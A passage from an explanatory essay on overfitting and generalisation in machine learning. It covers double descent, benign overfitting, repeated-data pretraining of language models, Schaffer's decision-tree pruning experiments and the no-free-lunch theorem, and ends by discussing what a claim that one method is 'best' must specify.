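Wyner and colleagues conclude that these methods work because they fit the data perfectly. Their comparisons don't establish this, because the random forest fits the data perfectly and also averages many trees, while the pruned tree does neither. The averaging alone might explain the forest's advantage.

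### Neural networks and random labels

A neural network computes its prediction through layers of simple units, whose connections have adjustable weights. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly picks a few training cases at random and changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss on them. Large networks often have many more weights than training cases.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained networks on 50,000 small images in ten classes. They then replaced every label with a random one and trained again with the same settings. The networks fitted the random labels too, and training took only slightly longer. The table shows some of the results. Inception and AlexNet are network designs for images.

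| Network | Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, trained on randomly cropped images | True | 100% | 89.3% |
| Inception | True | 100% | 85.8% |
| AlexNet | True | 100% | 76.1% |
| General-purpose network with three hidden layers | True | 100% | 52.4% |
| Inception | Random | 100% | 9.8% |

These results rule out explanations based only on the set of models a network can represent, the number of training cases and the training error. All three were the same for Inception whether the labels were true or random, so a guarantee based only on them must allow for an error of 90%, even for the network trained on true labels. Bounds based on counting models or on the VC dimension are guarantees of this kind.

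Regularisation, meaning anything added to training to discourage extreme fits, doesn't explain the results either. Weight decay, a common form, steadily shrinks the weights towards zero. On a larger collection of images with 1,000 categories, switching off all regularisation lowered test accuracy from 77.8% to 59.8%. That is a large loss, but 59.8% is still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

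### Double descent

In the traditional account, test error first falls as a model gets larger, then rises as the model starts to fit noise. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), Belkin and colleagues found that test error could fall again once the model grew past the size needed to fit the training data perfectly. They called this pattern double descent. Wilson traces it back to at least 1989 in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025).

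Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, reproduced double descent in least squares, which predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of features and chooses the weights that minimise the squared training error. Suppose there are $k$ training cases, $p$ features with $p<k$, and noise of variance $\sigma^2$. For large samples, *When predict can also explain*, a neuroscience paper, gives the error beyond the unavoidable noise as

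$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{p}{k}.$$

With half as many features as cases, this equals the noise variance. With 90% as many, it is nine times the noise variance, and it grows without limit as the number of features approaches the number of cases. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the model then has just enough freedom to fit the sample, which makes it extremely sensitive to noise. The weights must take whatever values fit the noise, however extreme.

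When there are more features than cases, infinitely many sets of weights fit perfectly. The usual method picks the set with the smallest norm, which means the smallest sum of squared weights. Suppose the only training case has features 2 and 1 and an outcome of 5. Weights of 2.5 and 0 fit it, as do weights of 0 and 5, but weights of 2 and 1 fit it with the smallest norm.

Stochastic gradient descent finds this solution even without a penalty on large weights. Zhang and colleagues explain that if the weights start at zero, each update adds a multiple of some training case's features to them. In the example, the weights can therefore only be multiples of (2, 1), and the only multiple that fits is (2, 1) itself. The same argument works with many training cases.

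This preference can make a perfect fit nearly harmless. Suppose there are 100 training cases and one useful feature with variance 1, and the outcome equals that feature plus noise with variance 1. We then add irrelevant features, independent and normally distributed, and use the perfect fit with the smallest norm. The last column gives the squared error beyond the unavoidable noise.

| Irrelevant features | Variance of each | Extra error |
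|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1/110 | About 10 |
| 200 | 1/200 | About 1 |
| 10,000 | 1/10,000 | About 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 1 | About 1 |

With 110 irrelevant features, the model can barely fit the noise and needs large weights to do it. With 10,000 weak ones, each training case has an almost unique pattern of irrelevant values, and the model can fit that case's noise with tiny weights spread over the whole pattern. A new case has a different pattern, so the fitted noise barely affects its prediction.

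If the 10,000 irrelevant features vary as much as the useful one, the preference for small weights makes the model's predictions worse. The model can fit the training data almost entirely with the irrelevant features, and it gives the useful feature a weight of about 0.01 instead of 1.

Even in the best of these cases, the perfect fit brings no advantage. A regression on the useful feature alone would have an extra error of about 0.01. Larger models can predict better than smaller ones when the added features carry information about the outcome, but *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that double descent doesn't mean they always do.

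### When is overfitting benign?

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the smallest-norm fit predicts almost as well as the best possible weights. Let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ be the variances of the data along uncorrelated directions, which in the example are simply the variances of the features. Define

$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

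Both count how many directions remain after the $k$ largest, giving less credit when a few of them dominate. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ is at least a constant times the number of cases $n$. Overfitting is benign, meaning that the extra error approaches zero as the data grow, if these three ratios all approach zero:

- $r_0/n$, so that the total variance is small enough for the useful pattern to survive
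- $k^*/n$, so that there are few important directions compared with the number of cases
- $n/R_{k^*}$, so that there are many unimportant directions in which to store the noise

With 10,000 weak irrelevant features, the ratios are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. If those features have a variance of 1, $r_0/n$ rises to 100. With only 200 irrelevant features, $n/R_{k^*}$ can't fall much below 0.5. So having more weights than cases is necessary but far from sufficient.

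The conditions can be restrictive. If the data have infinitely many directions and the variances don't change with the sample size, the $k$th largest variance must fall almost exactly as fast as $1/k$. A much wider range of variance patterns works when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of cases. Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't directly cover deep neural networks, because it assumes the data are made up of independent components.

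### Does this overturn the older theory?

*A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) argues that double descent in trees and least squares comes from the way researchers measured model size. Belkin and colleagues began their tree experiment by increasing the number of leaves in a single tree. Once that tree couldn't grow further, they added more fully grown trees and averaged their predictions. The test error began its second fall exactly where they switched from adding leaves to adding trees. Curth and colleagues could move the peak in test error, or remove it, by switching earlier.

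They propose measuring size by how strongly a prediction depends on individual training cases. All the methods they examine predict a weighted combination of training outcomes. If $s_i(x)$ is the weight on case $i$ when predicting for a new case $x$, the effective number of parameters is

$$n \times \text{the average over new cases of } \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(x)^2.$$

With 10,000 training cases, a tree with one case per leaf bases each prediction on a single case, so it has 10,000 effective parameters. A forest that spread the weight evenly over 20 cases would have 500, even though it contains far more leaves. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the number of effective parameters, they recovered the traditional curve, in which error falls once and then rises once.

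Their experiments also help answer the question that Wyner and colleagues left open. When the number of trees was fixed and the trees grew larger, test error fell and then either rose or levelled off. With more trees, test error depended less on the size of each tree. So averaging seems to make a perfect fit mostly harmless, but this doesn't show that the perfect fit causes the success. Curth and colleagues left deep networks out of their study, and *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) still describes a complete theory of double descent as elusive.

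Wilson argues that we don't need new theory for neural networks either, because an old bound already covers them. Before seeing the data, assign each model $h$ a weight $P(h)$, with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model satisfies

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

This bound can be small for some models even when the set of models is enormous, unlike the simple bound based on the number of models. For example, we can give a model the weight $2^{-b}$, where $b$ is the length in bits of its shortest description in some fixed code. Suppose a network fits 50,000 images perfectly and we can compress it to 10,000 bits. With $\delta = 5\%$, its true error is then at most 26%. If a network instead fits 50,000 random labels from ten classes, its description must encode those labels, which normally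 takes at least 166,000 bits. The bound then exceeds 100%, which is consistent with the fact that such a network can only guess the labels of new images. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% for a real network with millions of weights on the images that Zhang and colleagues used.

Wilson advises allowing very flexible models but preferring simple ones among those that fit. In one illustration, a polynomial with powers up to 15 was fitted with a penalty that was larger for higher powers. Across several patterns and sample sizes, it predicted at least as well as both a polynomial limited to powers up to two and one fitted without this penalty.

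Wilson describes an experiment by Chiang and colleagues, who drew network weights at random until they found a set with low training loss. The resulting networks predicted about as well as ones trained by stochastic gradient descent, so the training method need not be the reason a network predicts well. In such cases, most of the weight settings that fit the data may also predict well.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that this doesn't explain why simple models should predict well. A model's description length depends on the code, and a model with a short description in one code can have a long one in another. Wilson's bound is valid for any code chosen in advance, but it is small only if some model with a short description in that code also fits the data. Whether such a model exists depends on the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues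 know of no theorem that links an individual model's simplicity to good prediction without assuming something of this kind about the data.

Their objection seems right, and one of Zhang and colleagues' own results supports it. On images of handwritten digits, the smallest-norm fit had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After they transformed the images to bring out edges and textures, the norm rose to 390 but the test error fell to 0.6%. A smaller norm didn't mean better predictions once the features changed. Wilson's bound is still useful because it gives a guarantee for networks that turn out to be compressible.

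### Language models that reread the same text

Language models are a more recent example of large models that do overfit. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that the computing power spent on pretraining grows about fourfold each year, while web text grows by about 3%. Developers may therefore have to train on the same text many times. A language model's loss measures how little probability it gives to the actual next token, so lower is better.

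Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a model with 300 million parameters improved over the first passes through the text, but its loss on new text eventually rose. Even when they tuned the number of passes for each model size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Researchers who proposed an influential formula for repeated data in 2023 had assumed that more passes never raise the loss, but they had left out most of the runs that overfitted.

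Stronger regularisation restored the benefit of size. When Kim and colleagues tuned weight decay along with the learning rate and the number of passes, the best value for the two largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual setting. The loss then fell steadily with the number of parameters $N$, in billions, and closely followed

$$\frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43.$$

The loss is 3.60 for the model with 300 million parameters and 3.47 for the one with 1.4 billion. This agrees with theory for least squares, where well-tuned regularisation removes the peak in double descent.

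Other work also suggests that regularisation is important. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also describes how repeated text stops helping after a few passes, and further training then raises the loss on new text. Diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden words, had seemed to resist this much better than ordinary ones. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), however, the two kinds of model had similar losses after training on 100 million tokens with strong weight decay (3.42 for the ordinary model and 3.48 for the diffusion model). Much of the diffusion models' earlier advantage may therefore have come from the hidden words acting as regularisation. Network design also affects overfitting. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models, which use only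 some of their parameters for each token, overfit more to repeated text.

Kim and colleagues also averaged the predictions of several language models, much as a random forest averages trees. They trained models with 300 million parameters that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training text. Averaging three of these models gave a lower loss than the 3.43 they predicted for a single model of unlimited size. They estimated that averaging an unlimited number of them would give a loss of 3.34.

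That estimate fell to 3.27 when each model made more passes through the text with less weight decay. These figures are extrapolations, but the differences are larger than the variation of up to 0.02 that Kim and colleagues found between repeated estimates for single models. As with the trees in a forest, fitting the training data more closely made each model worse on its own but improved the average. A lower training loss can therefore help or hurt, depending on how the method uses the model. Training error can't rank models that all fit perfectly, so how well a method predicts then depends on which of them it tends to select and whether that tendency suits the data.

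## Does guarding against overfitting always help?

Pruning rarely made predictions much worse in Esposito and colleagues' experiments, and van der Linden and colleagues found that tuning made optimal trees more accurate. But pruning doesn't always help, even when labels are noisy. In *Overfitting Avoidance as Bias*, Schaffer (1993) constructed noisy problems on which the unpruned tree predicts better, and argued that pruning had succeeded because of the problems researchers chose to test it on.

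### Simple and complicated rules

Each case in these experiments had five independent yes/no features, each true half the time, so the 32 possible inputs (combinations of feature values) were equally common. A rule gave every input an outcome, and a fixed share of the recorded outcomes were then flipped at random. For each kind of rule, Schaffer drew 25 training sets of 50 cases and grew a greedy tree on each until no split lowered the impurity. A second tree came from cost-complexity pruning, with the penalty chosen by ten-fold cross-validation.

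Cross-validation could leave the tree unpruned, so the experiments compare never pruning with pruning when the data seem to call for it. Schaffer knew the rules and could calculate each tree's true accuracy. The table shows the results with 10% label noise, which limits accuracy to 90%. The averages cover only the trials in which the two trees differed in accuracy.

| The outcome is positive when | Trials that differed | Pruned tree better | Accuracy, pruned | Accuracy, full |
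|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first feature is true | 18 | 18 | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| The first is true, or the second and third both are | 17 | 16 | 85.4% | 79.6% |
| An odd number of features are true (parity) | 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 64.5% |
| A random rule says so (new rule in each trial) | 5 | 1 | 74.5% | 79.0% |

Parity extends the exclusive-or pattern to five features. A tree needs all 32 leaves to represent it, so any pruned tree is too small.

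More label noise didn't make pruning more useful on the complicated rules. With random rules and 20% noise, the trees differed in 12 trials and the full tree was better in 11 of them, with an average accuracy of 68.6% against 61.6% for the pruned tree. On parity with 25% noise, the full tree was better in all 17 trials that differed. As noise increased, the two methods produced different trees more often, and the pruned tree was usually worse.

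At 10% noise, pruning gained an average of about 5.5 and 3.9 percentage points on the two simple rules over all 25 trials, and lost about one point on parity and on random rules. Someone who thought simple and complicated rules equally likely would still have good reason to prune. At higher noise levels, the average loss reached 4.7 points on parity and 3.4 on random rules.

### Why the full tree wins on random rules

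Drawing a rule at random amounts to tossing a fair coin for each of the 32 inputs. The tosses are independent, so even a thousand cases with one input don't help predict the outcome for another. The best guess for an input is therefore the outcome recorded most often for that input. If the training data don't contain the input, both guesses are equally good.

Suppose all the training cases in a leaf of the full tree have the same outcome. The leaf's label is then the best guess for every input in the leaf that appears in the training data. Pruning may merge the leaf with others, which either keeps the label for all of the leaf's inputs or reverses it for all of them. Pruning therefore can't raise expected accuracy, and it lowers it whenever it reverses the label of such a leaf, because it replaces the best guesses with worse ones.

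Take two neighbouring inputs and 20% label noise. The training data contain one case with the first input, recorded as positive, and three with the second, all recorded as negative. The full tree separates the two inputs, while the pruned tree predicts negative for both. If a separate coin toss decided each outcome, the full tree is right about the first input with probability 80% and the pruned tree with probability 20%. But if the rule gives both inputs the same outcome, all four cases are evidence about one question. The probability that the shared outcome is negative is then

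$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2+0.2^2} \approx 94\%,$$

so the pruned tree is very likely right and the full tree wrong. The earlier calculation in which larger leaves suppressed noise assumed that all inputs in a leaf share an outcome.

The proof doesn't depend on the number of features or training cases, on how common each input is, or on how noisy the labels are, as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. It covers most well-known pruning methods, however they decide what to cut. But it assumes that all rules are equally likely and that only the labels contain errors.

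Schaffer says the argument is not fully formal, and one step is too general because it assumes that a leaf's majority label is always the best single label for its inputs. Suppose a leaf contains three negative cases that share one input and two positive cases that each have a different input. The majority is negative, but at 20% noise a positive label would be right about more of the three inputs on average (1.6 against 1.4). A fully grown tree would almost always split such a leaf, so the conclusion holds for the trees in the experiments, but it is less secure for trees that stop growing early.

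The same argument applies to cross-validation. If all rules are equally likely, nothing in the training data can show that the smaller tree is better, so cross-validation selects it only by luck. Schaffer contrasts this with testing the finished trees on new cases, which helps to choose between them under any rule. But an analyst who has new cases could also add them to the training set and grow a full tree on all the data. Even if one pruned tree beat another on the new cases, that wouldn't show that it would beat the full tree grown on the larger sample.

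Schaffer argues that a decision tree can be too simple even when it fits noisy data as closely as possible. This counters a common argument for pruning, which holds that such a tree must be too complicated. With five training cases, the usual methods produce at most five leaves, so if the rule being learned needs fifty, the tree is too small however noisy the labels are.

### Pruning as an inductive bias

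Schaffer concludes that pruning is an inductive bias, meaning a preference for some models over others that doesn't come from their fit to the data. Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, give an example in which a program learns which blocks stay put on a table from two cases, a small blue cube that stays put and a small red sphere that rolls off. A program that favours size and colour may learn that blue blocks are stable, while one that favours shape may learn that cubes are. Both rules fit the two cases, but only the second correctly predicts that a blue sphere will roll off. The preference for shape works because the stability of real blocks depends on their shape.

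A size limit and a leaf penalty are different kinds of bias. Sterkenburg and colleagues distinguish a restriction, which rules some models out, from a preference, which ranks the models that remain. A depth limit of four is a restriction because it excludes the full parity tree regardless of the data. A leaf penalty is a preference, and enough evidence can outweigh it.

Schaffer compares such a bias with two ways to get better at predicting an unfair coin. Someone who tosses the coin a number of times and predicts the more common side can improve by doubling the number of trial tosses, whichever way the coin leans. Predicting heads whenever at least a third of the tosses come up heads helps only if most of the coins lean towards heads. In Schaffer's view, researchers had treated pruning as if it were like adding tosses, when it is more like lowering the threshold for predicting heads.

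### Recoding the features

Whether a rule is simple depends on which features we use to describe each case. Suppose we replace the features $A_1,\dots,A_5$ with $B_1,\dots,B_5$, where $B_i$ is true if an odd number of the first $i$ original features are true. This loses no information, because we can recover either version from the other. For example, true, true, true, false, true becomes true, false, true, true, false. But parity is now just $B_5$, which takes a single split, so pruning should help as much as it did when the outcome equalled the first feature. A rule that was just $A_2$ is now the exclusive-or of $B_1$ and $B_2$, which is true when they differ.

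Schaffer also recoded the inputs at random, with a new code in each trial and 20% label noise. When the outcome originally equalled one feature, the full tree was better in all seven trials where the trees differed. Other rules gave different results, depending on how many of the 32 inputs had a positive outcome, which recoding can't change.

| Inputs with a positive outcome | Full tree better | Accuracy, full | Accuracy, pruned |
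|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 of 7 | 65.5% | 60.2% |
| 20 | 5 of 12 | 60.0% | 61.4% |
| 24 | 7 of 21 | 65.1% | 67.2% |
| 28 | 0 of 19 | 63.7% | 71.6% |
| 32 | 0 of 22 | 63.8% | 77.7% |

If nearly all inputs have the same outcome, a small tree is close to right however the data are encoded. This fits Esposito and colleagues' result for the Swiss heart patients, nearly all of whom were in the same class. In real data, though, some inputs are far more common than others, and Schaffer warns that the share of positive cases then doesn't show how simple the rule is.

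### Errors in the features

Errors in the features can also reverse the result. Schaffer kept the random rules and the 20% label noise, but also flipped each feature with probability 20%. The pruned tree was better in 14 of the 20 trials that differed, although its average lead was under one percentage point. All five features are correct in only $0.8^5$, or 33%, of cases. A case recorded under one input often belongs to a neighbouring one, so it makes sense to combine neighbouring cases because they provide evidence about each other.

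The pattern of errors matters as well as their number. When Schaffer flipped all five features together in 20% of cases, the pruned tree was better in eight trials and the full tree in seven. Replacing the whole input with a random one in 40% of cases also makes each feature wrong 20% of the time, but the full tree was then better in 11 of 14 trials. A random replacement gives no information about which inputs are similar, and it affects learning in much the same way as label noise.

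### The no-free-lunch theorem

The same idea, that all rules are equally likely, leads to a broader result about every learning method. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved what researchers now call the no-free-lunch theorem. It concerns a learner's error on inputs outside the training set. Let $X$ be a finite set of inputs, $f$ a rule that gives each input one of two outcomes, and $A(S)$ the model that a learner $A$ produces from a training set $S$. Write $R_{\text{unseen}}$ for the error on inputs that don't appear in $S$. If $S$ leaves out at least one input, then for every learner

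$$\frac{1}{2^{|X|}}\sum_{f} R_{\text{unseen}}\big(A(S),f\big) = \frac12.$$

The sum runs over all $2^{|X|}$ rules, and $S$ contains the same inputs each time, labeled by $f$. With $k$ possible outcomes, the average error is $1-1/k$.

Wolpert's own version is more general and also allows random outcomes. Loosely, for any two learners, each has the lower expected error on unseen inputs for equally many possible targets. This is true even if one uses cross-validation and the other uses "anti-cross-validation", which picks the candidate with the highest cross-validation error.

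Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, presented a closely related result. If we count accuracy above 50% as positive performance and accuracy below it as negative, a learner's performance on unseen inputs adds up to zero over all learning situations. Harris (2001), in *Information Gain Versus Gain Ratio*, states what follows for two learners $L_0$ and $L_1$. Let $V$ list the probability of a positive outcome for each input, and let $G_V(L)$ be a learner's expected accuracy on inputs outside a random training set. If the training set has fewer cases than there are inputs that can occur, then

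$$\int \big[G_V(L_0)-G_V(L_1)\big]\,dV = 0,$$

where the integral gives every possible list of probabilities the same weight.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorem with eight kinds of oatmeal, but the example works equally well with loans. Suppose three yes/no features divide applicants into eight kinds. A bank has seen six of these kinds, and all six repaid. Each of the other two kinds could repay or default, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows how often three sets of predictions about these two kinds would be wrong.

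| What the two unseen kinds do | Predict that both repay | Predict that both default | Predict that only the first repays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both repay | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Only the first repays | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Only the second repays | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Both default | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The one remaining set of predictions, that only the second repays, also averages 50%, so any learner must average 50%. If the four possibilities are equally likely, six repaid loans out of six give the bank no reason to expect that a seventh will be repaid.

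Schaffer's 1993 experiments instead scored trees on all 32 inputs. A training set of 50 cases misses about 6.5 of these on average. The theorem applies to the missing inputs, so neither tree can beat guessing on them when rules are random. The full tree's lead comes from the other 25 or so, where it reproduces the recorded outcomes and the pruned tree changes some of them. The full tree was therefore the better method in these experiments, which doesn't contradict the theorem.

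With more features, a new case almost never repeats an old one, so scoring on all inputs gives nearly the same result as scoring only on unseen ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a bound on the difference for yes/no features when all inputs are equally common. With 40 features and fewer than a million training cases, the two expected errors differ by less than about one in a million. In a world of random rules, pruned and full trees would both be wrong about half the time, and pruning would do almost no harm.

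### Are all rules equally likely?

There are $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, rules for five yes/no features. Only 12 of them need at most one split. Two of these ignore the features, and the other ten depend on a single feature. If all rules are equally likely, simple rules are very rare.

The assumption also implies that nobody can learn anything about cases they haven't seen. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that someone who applied it to the colour of the sky would think green as likely as blue tomorrow, even after a thousand years of blue skies.

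If the labels of Zhang and colleagues' images were a random draw from all possible labellings, a network should be right about 10% of the time on new images. The networks trained on the true labels did far better, so the assumption is false for those images.

In *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995) accept the conservation law but object that it adds up performance without regard to how probable each rule is. They propose weighting each rule by its probability. In the loan example, suppose there is a 70% chance that both unseen kinds repay and a 10% chance of each of the other three possibilities. The expected error is then 20% for predicting that both repay and 80% for predicting that both default.

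Even when some outcomes are more likely than others, all learners may have the same expected error. If there is a 40% chance that both unseen kinds repay, a 40% chance that both default, and a 10% chance of each mixed result, every set of predictions has an expected error of 50%, because each kind, taken alone, has an even chance of repaying. Rao and colleagues show that performance balances out only under symmetries of this sort, and they see no reason to expect them in the real world.

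Wolpert answered this kind of objection by arguing that the real distribution of problems may well be uneven, but it could favour a rival method. Anyone who wants a formal justification for their method therefore has to show that the distribution favours it. Wolpert also averaged over possible distributions and again found as many that favour one learner as the other.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that averaging over distributions repeats the original assumption at a higher level, and that Wolpert has to justify it. They also question whether it makes sense to assign probabilities to learning problems. They argue convincingly against the claim that all methods are equivalent, but Wolpert is right that rejecting equal probabilities doesn't tell us which method to use. For example, a world in which most rules resembled parity would be far from random, and pruning would still do badly there.

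A weaker form of the theorem doesn't require assigning probabilities to rules. For any learner that uses only data, there is some problem on which it does badly and another learner does well. In a well-known version, the training set covers at most half of the inputs. On average over all rules, the learner is wrong on half of the remaining inputs, which is at least a quarter of all inputs, so for some rule it does at least that badly. A learner that always follows that rule would make no mistakes.

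*Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) considers this worst case when some inputs are much more common than others. It measures how spread out the inputs are by their Rényi entropy, which is low when a few inputs account for most cases. The original theorem no longer applies if we know that this entropy is low, because its worst case spreads the cases evenly over all inputs. Suppose 90% of applicants belong to 20 common kinds. With enough past loans, a bank will have seen all 20 many times and can do well on most new applicants just by remembering how earlier applicants of the same kind turned out. The paper proves a version of the theorem for such uneven inputs, in which the limitation is weaker but doesn't disappear.

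### What we can guarantee under any rule

In the theorems, a learner takes data and returns a model. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard methods need a second input. For instance, someone must choose a set of models $H$ before using empirical risk minimisation. That choice makes the assumption about the world, and we can judge the method by how well it does with a given $H$.

By this standard, some methods are better than others. The bound based on the number of models shows this. In the version that Sterkenburg and Grünwald use, which averages over training sets, the true error of empirical risk minimisation exceeds the lowest in $H$ by at most

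$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln |H|}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 training cases and the 12 rules that have at most one split, picking the rule with the lowest training error comes within 3.5 percentage points of the best of the 12. Picking the rule with the highest training error comes within 3.5 points of the worst. The first method therefore makes more sense, even when the true rule is unknown.

This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem, under which both methods are wrong half the time on average. With many features and a random rule, the best and worst models in $H$ are both wrong about half the time, so it hardly matters which one a method finds. Good learning methods do better only if $H$ contains a model that predicts well.

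Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a similar guarantee for a simplified form of cross-validation. It trains $m$ candidate methods on half the data and picks the one with the lowest error on the other half. The expected error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{n}}$$

above that of the best candidate trained on the same half. With 16 tree sizes, this is 5.3 points for 1,000 cases and 0.5 points for 100,000. The guarantee holds for parity and for random rules as well as for simple ones. It is compatible with Schaffer's results because it only limits how much tuning can lose. It also compares the chosen tree with trees grown on half the data, and a full tree grown on all of it might be better.

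*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that even when a method penalises complexity, its guarantees are relative to a restricted collection of models that someone must choose first. A bank can learn from such a guarantee that its method makes good use of small trees, but it still has to decide whether small trees suit its loans.

### Does the simplicity of real data justify pruning?

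*The Law of Conservation of Generalization Performance*, a section of Webb's work on Occam's razor, simply accepts that real-world tasks differ from the set of all possible tasks in ways that make the law irrelevant to them. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tried to measure the difference using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in a fixed programming language that produces given data. Almost no random data have a short program, because the chance that a random string of bits can be compressed by $k$ bits or more is at most $2^{1-k}$.

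A model that predicts well can also be used to compress the labels. Suppose a tree correctly predicts 9,000 of 10,000 loan outcomes. Recording the outcomes directly takes 10,000 bits. Recording the tree might take about 300 bits and recording its mistakes about 4,700, which saves 5,000 bits. If the outcomes were random, the probability of saving this much would be at most $2^{-4999}$. Goldblum and colleagues similarly used neural networks to compress the labels of image collections and of most of the tables they tried, and could confidently reject the idea that those labels were random.

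They also found that one preference can suit very different kinds of data. They arranged rows from tables, on subjects such as airline delays, as images and trained networks designed for pictures on them. The networks predicted well enough, and were compressible enough, for a guarantee to account for most of their accuracy. In separate experiments, the language model GPT-3 favoured number sequences with short descriptions, as did untrained language models.

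These results are good evidence that many real problems have structure that a general method can use, but they are weaker evidence for pruning trees. A program that computes the parity of 40 features is a few lines long, but a tree for it needs $2^{40}$ leaves. Real data can therefore be simple in Goldblum and colleagues' sense without having a small tree that predicts well. To justify pruning, we must also assume that the features in use make the rule simple to express as a tree. People often choose features because they expect each one to matter by itself, which may be why this assumption so often holds.

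### Can past success justify a bias?

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that experience alone can't justify a learning bias. By their argument, pruning's success on most earlier problems isn't enough to justify using it on the next one. If every sequence of rules is equally likely, then even knowing the complete rules for all past problems leaves every possible rule for the next problem equally likely. Learning which bias works is itself a learning problem, so the no-free-lunch theorem applies to it too.

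They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature follows a fixed function that turns each number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range, and it survives a day only if it returns the number it receives. After days with the inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor answers those three correctly. But if the first population contained all possible functions in equal numbers, only one survivor in 19 will be right about a new input. Selection helps with new inputs only if the first population already favoured some functions.

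The same three cases show why counting models can't settle the matter. One function that fits them is $f(x)=x$, which gives 0 at $x=0$. Another is

$$f(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11),$$

with remainders after division by 19, which gives 9 at $x=0$. The first belongs to a set of 361 straight-line functions. The second belongs to a set of 361 functions that all begin with $x^3-4x^2$. A guarantee based on the number of models is the same for both sets. The second set looks contrived because Ebtekar and colleagues built it around the three cases, but someone could have chosen it in advance, and if the second function were the true one it would be the better choice.

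Ebtekar and colleagues build their proposal on Solomonoff induction, which combines the predictions of all possible computer programs and gives shorter programs more weight. A program's length depends on the programming language, which is the difficulty that Sterkenburg and colleagues raised about simplicity in general. Ebtekar and colleagues address it by measuring length relative to all the information the learner can already reach. They prove that another method can predict better than theirs only to the extent that the other method contains additional information about the data.

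That guarantee doesn't assume that the world is simple. In a world of random rules, Solomonoff induction would predict as badly as every other method, and the theorem would ensure only that no method without inside information did much better. Sterkenburg and Grünwald's guarantees are similar, but they make the comparison with a chosen set of trees instead of all computable methods. Ebtekar and colleagues see preliminary evidence that the leading AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. But no computer can carry it out exactly, so an analyst with 50 cases and five features can't use it to decide whether to prune.

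## What must a claim that one method is best specify?

No method is best on every problem, so an analyst usually picks one that others have found to be best on similar problems. Such findings are hard to use because "best" can mean at least four things, and each meaning needs different evidence.

| What "best" means | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| The method finds the model with the lowest training error | A proof that no allowed model has a lower one |
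| It has the highest expected accuracy on one kind of problem | Tests on new cases from the same source, after training on several different samples |
| It has the highest average score on a benchmark | Results for every method on every data set in the benchmark |
| It is the best method for every problem | None, because the no-free-lunch theorem rules this out |

Even a claim about one kind of problem can refer to either a finished model or the method that produced it. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) gives an example of each. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells builds one finished model into it and can measure that model's accuracy on a large test set. A company that sells an e-mail program that learns to filter each user's junk mail needs a method that works well on many training sets,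 so it has to train each candidate method several times to compare them. Repeated training is especially important for decision trees, because adding or removing a few training cases can produce a very different tree.

A benchmark is a fixed collection of data sets on which researchers compare methods. Its results directly support only claims about those data sets, and they are a guide to a new problem only if that problem resembles the collection. No benchmark is a random sample of all problems. For example, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, examined 1,053 collections of tabular data (data in rows and columns, like the loans) and kept 51, rejecting the others for reasons such as duplication, small size or the lack of a real prediction task.

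### Choices that can reverse a ranking

The comparisons of optimal and greedy trees showed that the result can depend on the depth limit, the sample size and the data sets included.

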